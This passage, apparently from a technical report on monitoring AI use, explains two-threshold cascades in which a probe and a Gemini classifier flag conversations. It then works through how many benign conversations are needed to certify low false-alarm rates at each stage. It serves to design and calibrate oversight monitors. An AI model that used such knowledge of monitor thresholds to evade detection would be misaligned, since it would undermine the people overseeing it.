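Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and raises an alarm for those above the upper one, while a Gemini model classifies those in between. With about 8% of prompts sent to the Gemini model, this cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the Gemini model alone, although the error bars overlap. Because alarms above the upper threshold get no second check, that threshold needs a very low false-alarm rate of its own, which is difficult to estimate.

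A first-stage threshold that only sends conversations on for further review is much easier to set. With 10,000 benign conversations, setting the threshold at the 84th-highest score keeps the false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and the 464th-highest keeps it below 5%. The true rates average 0.84% and 4.64%, close to those limits. Dozens of observed scores lie above the first threshold and hundreds above the second, so no tail model is needed.

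The second stage still has to bring the whole system down to the strict target. If the first stage escalates 1% of benign conversations and the whole system may flag 1 in 100,000, the second stage may flag only 1 in 1,000 of those escalated. To certify that rate with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 3,000 escalated benign conversations, which takes about 300,000 benign conversations in total. A single monitor would need just as many to confirm the same false-alarm rate. The cascade does save computing, because the expensive classifier reads only the 3,000 escalated conversations, and a more accurate classifier should lose less recall at the strict threshold.
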